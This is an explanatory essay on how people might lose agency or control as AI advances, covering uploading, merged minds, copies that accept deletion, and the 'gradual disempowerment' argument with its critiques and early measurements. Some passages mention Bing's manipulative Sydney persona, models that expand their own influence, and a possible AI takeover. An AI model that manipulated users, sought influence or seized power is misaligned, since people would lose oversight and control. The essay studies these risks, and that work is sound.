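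McCluskey quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher: "What natural selection selects for is patience." Anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever they want it to contain, has a reason to survive, gather resources and multiply now. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with music should be just as keen to reach the next star as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Animals can't plan that far ahead, so they needed to evolve a direct drive to eat and breed. Among agents who can plan and pass on their goals accurately, selection would weed out the short-sighted but leave most other differences in values alone.

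This is the best reply to Bostrom, and it seriously weakens the idea that competition must end in mindless growth, but it depends on several things going right. A commenter on Shulman's post agrees that the strategy works but says it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answers that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human. Another commenter worries that the Eudaimonians might have to use all their resources to defend the stars they captured. McCluskey agrees that storing the instructions to value fun should take only a tiny fraction of the resources that intelligence takes, but he warns that people tend to underestimate how small disadvantages add up over many generations.

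Values could also drift without copying errors, which Bostrom accepts uploads could nearly eliminate by checking each copy against the original. Minds change when they learn, mature, acquire new abilities or combine with modules from other minds, and no checksum can detect whether an upload has slowly come to love its work more than the things it was working for. Shulman's probes avoid most of this drift because they are simple machines carrying a fixed instruction, unlike uploads that live and work in a society for thousands of subjective years.

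Patient people are also not necessarily decent. A fanatic who wants the whole universe to worship him is as patient as a philanthropist, and competition between planners gives no advantage to the kinder ones. Most people are not especially patient. They want good lives for themselves and those they know, fairly soon, and on Christiano's account such preferences lose influence to those of people who can wait. Even winners such as the Eudaimonians would have to live almost exactly like Locusts for billions of years before they could live any other way.

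## Could people be absorbed into machines or larger minds?

Bostrom's drudges and Hanson's ems displace people. People could also lose their place without any rival, by improving themselves one change at a time until little of the original person was left. Each change might cure an illness or sharpen a memory, and a sensible person might accept them all. She could end up as a program on someone else's computer, or as one part of a mind that thinks with many brains.

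### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known version in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A patient lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of her brain and writes a program that imitates what the layer does. A button lets her switch from the tissue to the program. If she presses it and notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and a computer does all her thinking.

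The button is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a program that imitated her brain perfectly would make her say she noticed nothing, whether or not her experience had changed.

Moravec also offered a gentler route, in which a computer monitors the signals between the two halves of the brain, learns to predict them, and fills in as the ageing brain fails. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, similarly propose an "exocortex", a prosthesis that works with the brain as closely as the parts of a brain work with each other. It could begin as a treatment for damage to an ageing cortex. As more tissue died, the exocortex would take over its functions, until the person existed only in the device.

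Sotala and Valpola base their case on how adaptable the cortex seems to be. When surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the region that normally handles sound, it learned to represent images. People who wear a display that presses patterns onto the tongue come to feel that they are seeing. Memories form in one part of the brain and gradually settle in another, and nobody notices them move. Sotala and Valpola infer that a person wouldn't feel her thinking move into an exocortex either. They expect the process to take months or years, because the brain and the device would have to learn to interpret each other's signals.

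They admit to skipping many engineering problems, and the hardware is far behind. They think a link that could merge minds would need at least millions of connections. The bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres has 200 to 250 million. The implant they cite from 2006 had 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, had 1,024.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that robots about the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons, with no need for surgery. They would first offer things like virtual reality from inside the nervous system, and would also connect the brain to outside computers. Kurzweil expects the machine part of a person's mind to keep growing while the biological part stays the same. If the two began equal and the machine part doubled every year,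 the biological part would do less than a thousandth of the thinking after ten years. The person would still have all their neurons, but disconnecting would mean giving up nearly all of their mind.

| Step | What the person gains | What she then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A device replaces damaged tissue | A lost sense, movement or memory | The device and whoever maintains it |
| The device takes on more of her thinking | More memory, and protection as the brain ages | Hardware that holds part of her mind |
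| She links it to other people's devices | Knowledge without study, and closer cooperation | Other people's honesty, and a shared technical standard |
| The brain dies and she runs entirely on a computer | Survival, if the program is still her | Whoever owns the computer and pays for its power |

Pacemakers already create the first sort of dependence, and few patients regret having one. The later steps differ because a supplier that raised its prices or went bankrupt could take away part of the customer's mind. An enhanced person might be able to do far more than before, and in that sense have more individual agency, but only while the supply continued.

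### Machines the size of molecules

Kurzweil's robots would need something like the molecular nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers", programmed machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Drexler calculated that if each one took a thousand seconds to copy itself, then starting from one there would be 2^36, or about 68 billion, after ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough material. A machine that could copy itself from ordinary matter might therefore consume the living world, an accident that became famous as "grey goo".

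That would be extinction rather than absorption. Drexler later argued that manufacturing needs no such machines. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix describe factories made of tiny machines that cannot move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Such a factory could produce goods very quickly without containing anything that copies itself independently. Phoenix and Drexler accept that someone could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it, and they want governments to ban it. They worry more about new weapons, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract funding.

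This removes the most dramatic danger but not the competitive pressure. A country with such factories would have the kind of economic and military advantage that, according to Dafoe, forces its neighbours to follow.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, doubted that assemblers were possible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, so there is no room for all the "fingers" needed to control them. He added that the fingers, also made of atoms, would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in every cell, already assemble molecules precisely. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so they can't make most of the materials that modern technology uses.

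Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build other complicated machines, since every animal is an example, but not that a dry, general-purpose version would work. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how well such manufacturing would eventually perform, and forty years after Drexler's book nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Kurzweil's version of absorption depends on that work succeeding, but an exocortex with ordinary electrodes and scanning a brain after death do not.

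### How close is brain emulation?

An upload needs a detailed map of one person's brain and a program that uses the map to simulate the brain's activity. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for the technology, and Sotala and Valpola inferred from it that uploads might be feasible by the middle of the century.

Maps of neural wiring have grown much larger since 1986, when biologists published one of a roundworm's 302 neurons. The FlyWire project finished mapping the brain of an adult fruit fly in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Its scientists had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and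 about a million times the volume of that sample.

Simulations have grown too. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from databases that combine measurements from many mice, so it lacks the memories and other individual features that an upload would have to capture.

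Research on the roundworm suggests that copying a mind would take more than a map of how its neurons connect. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for four decades and still can't reproduce everything the animal does. The diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next, or how chemicals drifting between cells alter their signals. Uploading a human mind therefore still looks distant, although advanced AI could shorten the work by an amount nobody can forecast with much confidence.

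### Minds that merge

If part of a person's thinking runs on a device, engineers can connect that device to someone else's. Sotala and Valpola call the result a coalesced mind. They start from split-brain surgery, in which surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres and the patient seems to end up with two separate streams of attention, each with its own knowledge and preferences. Joining two people's brains might reverse the process and leave one stream that can draw on both sets of memories.

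If two people joined by a direct link separated again, each would lose access to what the other knew. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could do better by running several streams of thought at once with a shared memory.

People might have ordinary reasons to merge their minds. An economist joined to a physicist could notice connections between their fields that neither would have known to look for. Partners in a project would no longer have to worry about each other slacking. Two minds with different goals could also form an alliance by merging and agreeing to pursue both sets of goals, after which neither could betray the other. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might merge fairly easily with one devoted to Sweden's.

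Many people would refuse to merge with other minds. Some would want to keep their own identities, their secrets, or secrets that friends had trusted them with. Merging could also be dangerous, since an enemy could prepare a flawed mind and send it to harm the group it joined. And two people who think they want the same thing may be wrong. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two communists who merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

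Among uploads, though, those who refused to merge could be at a disadvantage. Those willing to merge might do better work and earn more, so they could afford more copies of themselves. Over time, most of the population could descend from minds that cared little about remaining separate. Sotala and Valpola compare this with bacteria, which pick up useful genes from one another and don't need a strict genetic identity. In the extreme case, nearly all minds would share nearly all memories and differ only in their ultimate goals, and it might make more sense to consider the welfare of each goal than of each person.

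That extreme depends on copying knowledge without the desires that came with it, and Sotala and Valpola list whether this is possible among the questions they can't answer. A physicist's knowledge of physics may be hard to separate from her interest in it. If so, people who shared many memories would also come to share goals, which would reduce conflict but leave even less individuality.

### Copies that accept deletion

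Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The uploads never merge, so each copy still has its own thoughts, but it doesn't mind being deleted.

That willingness would be valuable to an employer. A firm could use such copies like Hanson's short-lived "spurs", starting each one from a state saved when the upload was rested and interested. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. The firm could also try a new teaching method or a software change on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. Most software changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so only a group that accepts many deletions could test them freely.

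Frequently restarted copies have no time to develop different values, so a superorganism could also trust its members. It could limit its numbers and keep its wages high without anyone enforcing the limit.

An upload might accept deletion because it regards it as mere forgetting, since a similar enough copy survives. Hanson expects uploads to see it this way. Or an upload might think that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier does for her country. Shulman notes that even a selfish upload has a reason to create this attitude in its copies. If A plans to become B and C and cares about both equally, A will want B and C to care equally about each other.

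Once competition has pushed wages down to the cost of running the hardware, a superorganism needs only a modest advantage to outbid everyone else for computers. Uploads that insisted on staying alive could no longer afford them. One country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled in weeks, a country that allowed them could soon be far richer and better armed. It might also be more willing to fight. Suppose whichever side strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. Citizens who care about their own survival would face a 90 per cent chance of death if their side struck first, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses by building more computers.

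This looks very bad for individual agency, at least to anyone who values her own continued life. Its effect on collective control is less clear. Shulman points out that teams of copies with known, stable values could police one another's territory and enforce treaties that mistrustful states cannot enforce today. The same copies could keep a world under either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

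### When the parts can no longer reproduce alone

Something like this has happened in biology. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified "major transitions" in which units that once lived independently became parts of something larger, as when single cells joined to form animals and solitary insects began living in colonies. The cells of animals and plants came from a union of two microbes, one of which survives as the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy.

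Such a transition requires more than close cooperation. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) quotes the requirement that units which could once replicate independently can afterwards replicate only as parts of the larger whole. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) explains that natural selection then acts on the whole and no longer on the parts separately. The whole must also keep conflict among its parts in check. For example, a liver cell that multiplies at the body's expense is cancerous, and its growth kills the body if unchecked.

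Human societies fail the main test, because people who depend on their country for food, law and medicine can still have children without anyone else planning it. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included the move from primate to human societies in their original list of major transitions, but critics objected that people had not become parts of a higher-level individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) likewise argues that human history may contain major transitions, but none that formed such an individual.

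Shulman's superorganisms come much closer. Their members are near-identical, like the cells of a body, and the group decides how many copies to make. But a stolen copy could still multiply on someone else's computer, so members refrain from reproducing because of their values, not because they are unable to. A merged mind that could no longer split would meet the requirement more fully.

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have asked whether ordinary humans could go through such a transition with AI. They imagine a system in which humans supply energy and reproduction while AI serves as the information centre, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They see early signs in AI's influence on whom people date and which jobs they get, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Hochberg says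 the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out three requirements for such a transition. Combinations of humans and AI would have to reproduce as combinations, their offspring would have to resemble them, and some combinations would have to do better than others because of traits they pass on. An AI system that everyone relies on but that never reproduces would change the conditions of human evolution without meeting these requirements. AI systems that multiplied and evolved on their own might meet them by forming partnerships with humans, as the two microbes did.

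In Rainey's other, simpler route, each child receives an AI system derived from the ones her parents used, so families pass on their AI along with their genes. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argued that this requires only copying the parents' algorithms to the child's device.

Copying software is easy, but the rest of the requirement is hard to meet. A human generation takes over twenty years, while AI companies now replace their models within months. Parents would have little reason to hand down an obsolete system when their child could have the current one. If every child gets the same current model, families will hardly differ in their AI, and selection will have almost no variation to act on. Above all, people can still have children without AI. Rainey considers a world in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction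 with particular AI systems, but that would be a deliberate and extreme policy, which governments could refuse.

His suggestion about businesses seems more plausible. Companies compete today, but they don't normally have offspring. If an AI system held a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy it to a new place, hire new staff and start a firm much like the first. Market competition would then favour the systems best at producing such descendants, and people would keep their jobs by complying with those systems. This could happen in years instead of generations. The employees would still have their own children, so even then they would not be parts of a new organism in the full sense.

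If a true transition did occur, humans would not necessarily be in charge. Rainey points out that one of the two ancient microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they invented AI. The new individual also might not be one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats whether it would be as a separate question that depends on how the combination is organised.

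People could lose individual agency long before they are absorbed into machines or larger minds. Someone who can't work, remember or decide without a system she doesn't control has already lost it, regardless of who decides whether she has children.

### Would the upload be the same person?

For someone deciding whether to upload her mind, it matters a great deal whether the upload would still be her. Uploading might save her life if so, but otherwise she would die and a different person would have her memories.

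Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes gradually replacing a brain with machine parts from scanning it and loading the result into a computer. If the scan left a woman alive, most people would say that she, not the program, was the real one, and it is hard to see why killing her should turn the program into her. Gradual replacement seems safer because there is never a second candidate for being her. If replacing one per cent of her brain doesn't end her life, replacing the next one per cent shouldn't either, and after a hundred such steps she is a machine.

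But the two methods can produce exactly the same program. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says he thinks a copy of him made by scanning would be someone else, yet he can't find a moment in gradual replacement when he would stop existing. One response is that a thing's identity depends on its history as well as its final state. Derek Parfit held instead that what matters is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, and that there may be no further fact about whether the survivor is "really" the same person.

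Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of respondents thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survived, and slightly fewer thought she died. The 2020 edition, which David Bourget and Chalmers report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, asked about uploading. About 27 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 54 per cent towards death. Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, reviews the arguments over consciousness and identity and finds it as unclear as ever whether we should move towards the technology.

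Competition would spread uploading even if no one knew whether people survive it. Suppose the majority is right and uploading kills. People who believe otherwise would upload anyway, and their copies would inherit the belief and multiply. Within a few years, nearly every mind in existence might be certain that uploading is safe, but only because the people who uploaded already believed it.

### Does agreeing to each step make the whole a choice?

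If nobody is forced, every step is legal, and each person understands each step before taking it, there is a good case that the result is their own choice. In ordinary life, a woman of seventy may have a career, a faith and a family that she would have rejected at twenty, and we don't usually say that someone took away her control over her life.

One difficulty is that each step can change the person who judges the next. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes someone who finds permanent bliss repellent. On a bad day she adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so she adjusts her brain again. Each version of her approves of the next, but the first would never have agreed to the last. The same thing happens to Bostrom's outsourcers if each rented module alters what they want from the next one. Ageing also changes people's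 judgement, but it isn't a product sold to them, and competition doesn't set its pace.

Even if her values stay fixed, a series of free and reasonable choices can lead her somewhere she would never have chosen. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn describes a man who wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, with a dial of a thousand settings above zero. Each week he can collect $10,000 by turning the dial up one setting, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always has a reason to take the money. Eventually he is in such agony that he would give it all back to return to zero. Quinn advises looking at the whole dial in advance, picking a stopping point and keeping to it.

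Someone considering an exocortex could follow that advice if she could see roughly where the steps lead and was able to stop. Both are doubtful. Nobody knows what it is like to have most of one's thinking done by a machine, and the earlier steps may make it impossible to go back. The disadvantage of stopping also grows as others continue. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict merging if those who accept it gain such an advantage at work that everyone else feels compelled to follow. A person who accepts because the alternative is unemployment has consented less freely than one who could have refused and kept her job.

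Even with full consent, people would have agency only as individuals. A billion people could each choose their next implant carefully without anyone asking whether the species should stop being biological, just as early farmers chose to farm their own fields without deciding that humanity should adopt agriculture. To set a stopping point for everyone, people would need a way to decide together and to enforce the decision on those who would rather go on.

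## Could people lose influence while staying as they are?

Someone who refuses every implant and never uploads her mind could still lose her influence. She would keep her body, her memories and her vote, but employers and officials might no longer need anything from her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could put almost everyone in this position, even if no AI system seized power and there were no sudden leap in what AI can do.

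Their argument concerns the economy, culture and the state, and it runs as follows:

1. All three serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the economy, culture and the state also serve people because they can't run without human labour, thought and cooperation.
3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that need.
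4. Whoever is in charge then has less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to object. Where a market or a government already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Each failure speeds up the others, because money buys political influence, laws shape markets, and culture affects both.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps can't even keep themselves alive.

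Earlier writers had described parts of this. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined groups of automated companies forming a self-sufficient part of the economy. An automated mine could sell ore to an automated factory that builds robots for the mine, and nobody would need to want what either made. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. A police force that used AI to reduce reported crime, for instance, might discourage people from reporting it. Christiano also feared that training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate a system. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of how the economy, culture and the state could each gradually serve people less well and worsen this problem in the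 others.

### Why the economy and culture need people

About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. Consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. These figures overlap, because the first counts income and the second counts spending. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. If AI did the work instead, people would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to make things for them.

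Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do those other tasks too. They expect competition to spread AI, since a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Expecting automation could also speed it up. If students expect AI to do accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have another reason to automate.

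Many economists would object that there is always more work to do, and that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain by trading with a better one. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, accepted this in principle when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in August 2025. But he thinks people may be too slow and unreliable to be worth the trouble of hiring. He notes that employers wouldn't want twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that the law forbids hiring them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that machines might one day do everything people can do for less than it costs to feed a person. Workers could still earn some wage, as the economic theory says, but it might be too low to live on.

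Culture has always depended on people to pass on beliefs, customs and stories, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to violence and sex. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without healthy human communities to carry them.

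Kulveit and colleagues give an early example in Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, because Sydney spread mainly through humans who found it fascinating. The cultural part of the argument is the least developed, and according to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said it may be the hardest to understand.

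### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The uploads who live off their investments and write poetry would be an extreme case, because they grow richer while their share of the world's wealth falls to almost nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous.

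| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or state payments but make few of the decisions | AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | Human art and customs thrive in a small corner of a culture that AI mostly produces | AI systems spread ideas that people can't follow, or that turn people against their own interests |
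| State | People still vote, but officials rely on AI to draft, interpret and enforce the law | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat, under laws they can't understand |

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the milder cultural outcome with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of them now make more elaborate traditional art than before and have stronger ties between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

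Duvenaud told Wiblin that relative disempowerment might be pleasant for a long time, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. He expects serious trouble when that economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce. If a family's income doubled while the price of land rose tenfold, the family could afford only a fifth as much land as before. Other people or AI systems might also resent the family's garden, because the same acre could power millions of digital minds.

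Relative disempowerment would already be a loss of collective control. It might not reduce individual agency at first, since a person with a generous income and no job may have more choice about how to spend her days than almost anyone now. She would keep that freedom only as long as whoever controlled the rest of the economy left her alone.

### When a government stops living on its citizens' taxes

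Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from outside sources, such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and the government can pay to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put ordinary governments in a similar position.

If a government gets $90 of every $100 of its revenue from people's wages and spending, a strike that halts half of all work would cost it about $45 of every $100. If firms then replace most of their workers and the government taxes the profits from AI instead, until only $10 of every $100 comes from people, the same strike would cost it about $5.

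The government's reasons for spending money would change too. Schools help pay for themselves when educated workers produce most of the tax revenue, but once AI produces most of it, a new power station brings in more than a new school. According to Kulveit and colleagues, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. An autocrat who didn't need educated workers would have less reason to make those investments.

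By this time most people would live on payments from the state. Those payments would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but they would also let the government threaten to withhold citizens' income, as citizens could once threaten to withhold the government's.

People could still protest, but AI surveillance might identify the organisers before a march began. Human police sometimes refuse orders to clear the streets, and automated police would not. Elections might continue, although politicians would depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. A government with less to fear or gain from its citizens would lose less by taking away their rights.

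Duvenaud thinks a government might even feel forced to crack down on protest. If a basic income were people's only source of money, he told Wiblin, they could get ahead only by campaigning for a larger share. Most people today have jobs and can't spend all day blocking roads. If 30 or 40 per cent of them had the time, he thinks, a government that allowed as much disruption as it does now would collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing political power while having more time and ability than ever to cause trouble. Duvenaud agreed and said this was why governments would crack down.

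The comparison with oil states supports only part of this account. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so outside income doesn't automatically destroy institutions that already work. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them as teachers, soldiers and officials. A state run by AI would not need its people for taxes or labor, which has not been true of any oil state.

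### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response.

- **Measurement.** Governments and researchers could track how much of the economy AI accounts for, how many major corporate decisions it makes, and how much popular culture it produces.
- **Limits on AI.** Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people.
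- **More human influence.** Democracies could become faster and more representative, and people could have AI delegates that argue for their interests.
- **Research on whole societies.** Scholars could study how to keep a mixture of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values, which is a different problem from making one AI system obedient.

The paper predicts that limits on AI will work mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable the forbidden AI is, the more companies can gain by evading the rule. If only some countries adopt such rules, the countries whose people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies, so the remedies depend on international coordination. The paper says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and its list of remedies supports this, since one item, "Making institutions more robust to human obsolescence", restates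 the problem.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example was the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud used the same example when Wiblin put it to him that if people own the AI systems, they should receive the profits and be richer than ever. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings similarly went from holding absolute power to being figureheads.

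The example of the aristocrats is weaker than it first appears. They held most of their wealth in land, while an investor today can buy a fund that holds a small piece of every listed company and adds new ones as they grow. The aristocrats also fell behind other people, but as Duvenaud understands it, they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, which is far from absolute disempowerment.

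He worries more broadly that other people, or other minds, might stop respecting human property. He imagines a small group that owns an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but produces nothing and doesn't understand how any of it works. Still, he told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. On the evidence he gives, ownership seems to protect people fairly well against poverty but poorly against losing influence. Anyone without investments would lack this protection and depend on redistribution, and therefore on votes.

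Duvenaud doubts that votes would be enough. He expects politicians to promise to save jobs or keep humans in charge, and then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it. Voters would replace them with others in the same position. He points out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. His argument is close to Dafoe's account of military and economic competition, and both apply less to a government with weak rivals, which would have more freedom to do as its voters asked.

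Hanson used retired people as evidence that property can stay safe. They also suggest that people can keep political influence without working, because politicians in rich democracies still compete for their votes. But those countries depend on the work of younger people, and nobody knows whether voters would keep the same influence if hardly anyone worked.

### Would loyal AI protect people?

An AI system is aligned with someone if it reliably does what that person wants. If everyone had such a system, it could warn them about a law that threatened their rights, find others who objected and help them organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But an aligned AI does not guarantee that its user gets what she wants from the world. Chin and colleagues complain that people often confuse losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to influence the world in ways they want.

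Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours two reasons why loyal AI might not be enough. First, people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have before world wars. A video producer with a perfectly loyal AI might still have to make clickbait, because viewers would otherwise go elsewhere. Second, governments might not let citizens have AI that is fully loyal to them. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help build a bomb, but a government might also want it to refuse to help organise a very effective protest. The government could keep unrestricted systems for itself and leave everyone else with what Duvenaud calls "hobbled civilian versions".

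The second reason is more troubling, because aligned AI could also make coordination easier. Duvenaud concedes that better foresight and stronger competition would have opposite effects, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger. But if governments restricted what civilian AI could do, people would lose its help when they most needed it against the state.

### Would people let it happen?

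Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He says they are technologically deterministic and include only feedback that makes the problem worse. A realistic account would also need feedback that slows the process, such as layoffs leading to strikes that bring about new rules.

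Disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees a similar response beginning today and cites the writers' unions that used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy because of it.

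He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both AI and public debate. People may also act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that occurs because people expect a technological breakthrough. If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, their reaction could keep it from coming true.

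He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, but they do consider whether the state could restrain the market, or voters could restrain the state. They argue that such efforts may only move the weakness somewhere else. They also discuss revolution, and think AI-equipped security forces might prevent it.

Jedlička's examples are inconclusive. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and strikes work only against employers who need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance has its best chance early, while firms and governments still depend on human work. The two accounts are compatible if the outcome depends on when people resist. Jedlička allows that people could lose influence gradually for a long time before unrest broke out, and he notes that a failed uprising could strengthen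 those already in power. He doesn't specify when resistance would succeed, and he says his framework is not a complete predictive model.

In his interview, a year before this critique appeared, Duvenaud called himself an amateur in the social sciences and hoped that sociologists, historians and economists would feel provoked into doing better. He also predicted mass activism, so he doesn't expect people to stay passive. He thinks people will most likely lose some influence slowly, until the military is largely automated or citizens have little connection to the state, and then lose the rest quickly in a coup or an AI takeover. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. That figure is a personal judgement that covers sudden catastrophes as well as slow ones, and no one could calculate it from the argument.

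### What researchers can measure so far

Labour's share of GDP is the obvious number to watch, since it should eventually fall towards zero if the argument is right. The figures Kulveit and colleagues cite show no such fall, which is some comfort, but it might not last. In a simplified model they adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Good wages today therefore don't show whether a collapse will follow. The labour share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to record AI's share of GDP separately from that of other capital.

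There is clearer evidence that people are delegating longer pieces of work. Anthropic tracks how long its programming tool, Claude Code, works before handing control back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these times rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so users' growing willingness to let the tool run may have contributed. But this doesn't measure how much people let AI decide, because a programmer who leaves Claude Code running for 45 minutes may still decide what to build and whether to use the result.

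*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment in everyday AI use, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts against her values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it anyway, she has acted against her values, even though her beliefs and values haven't changed.

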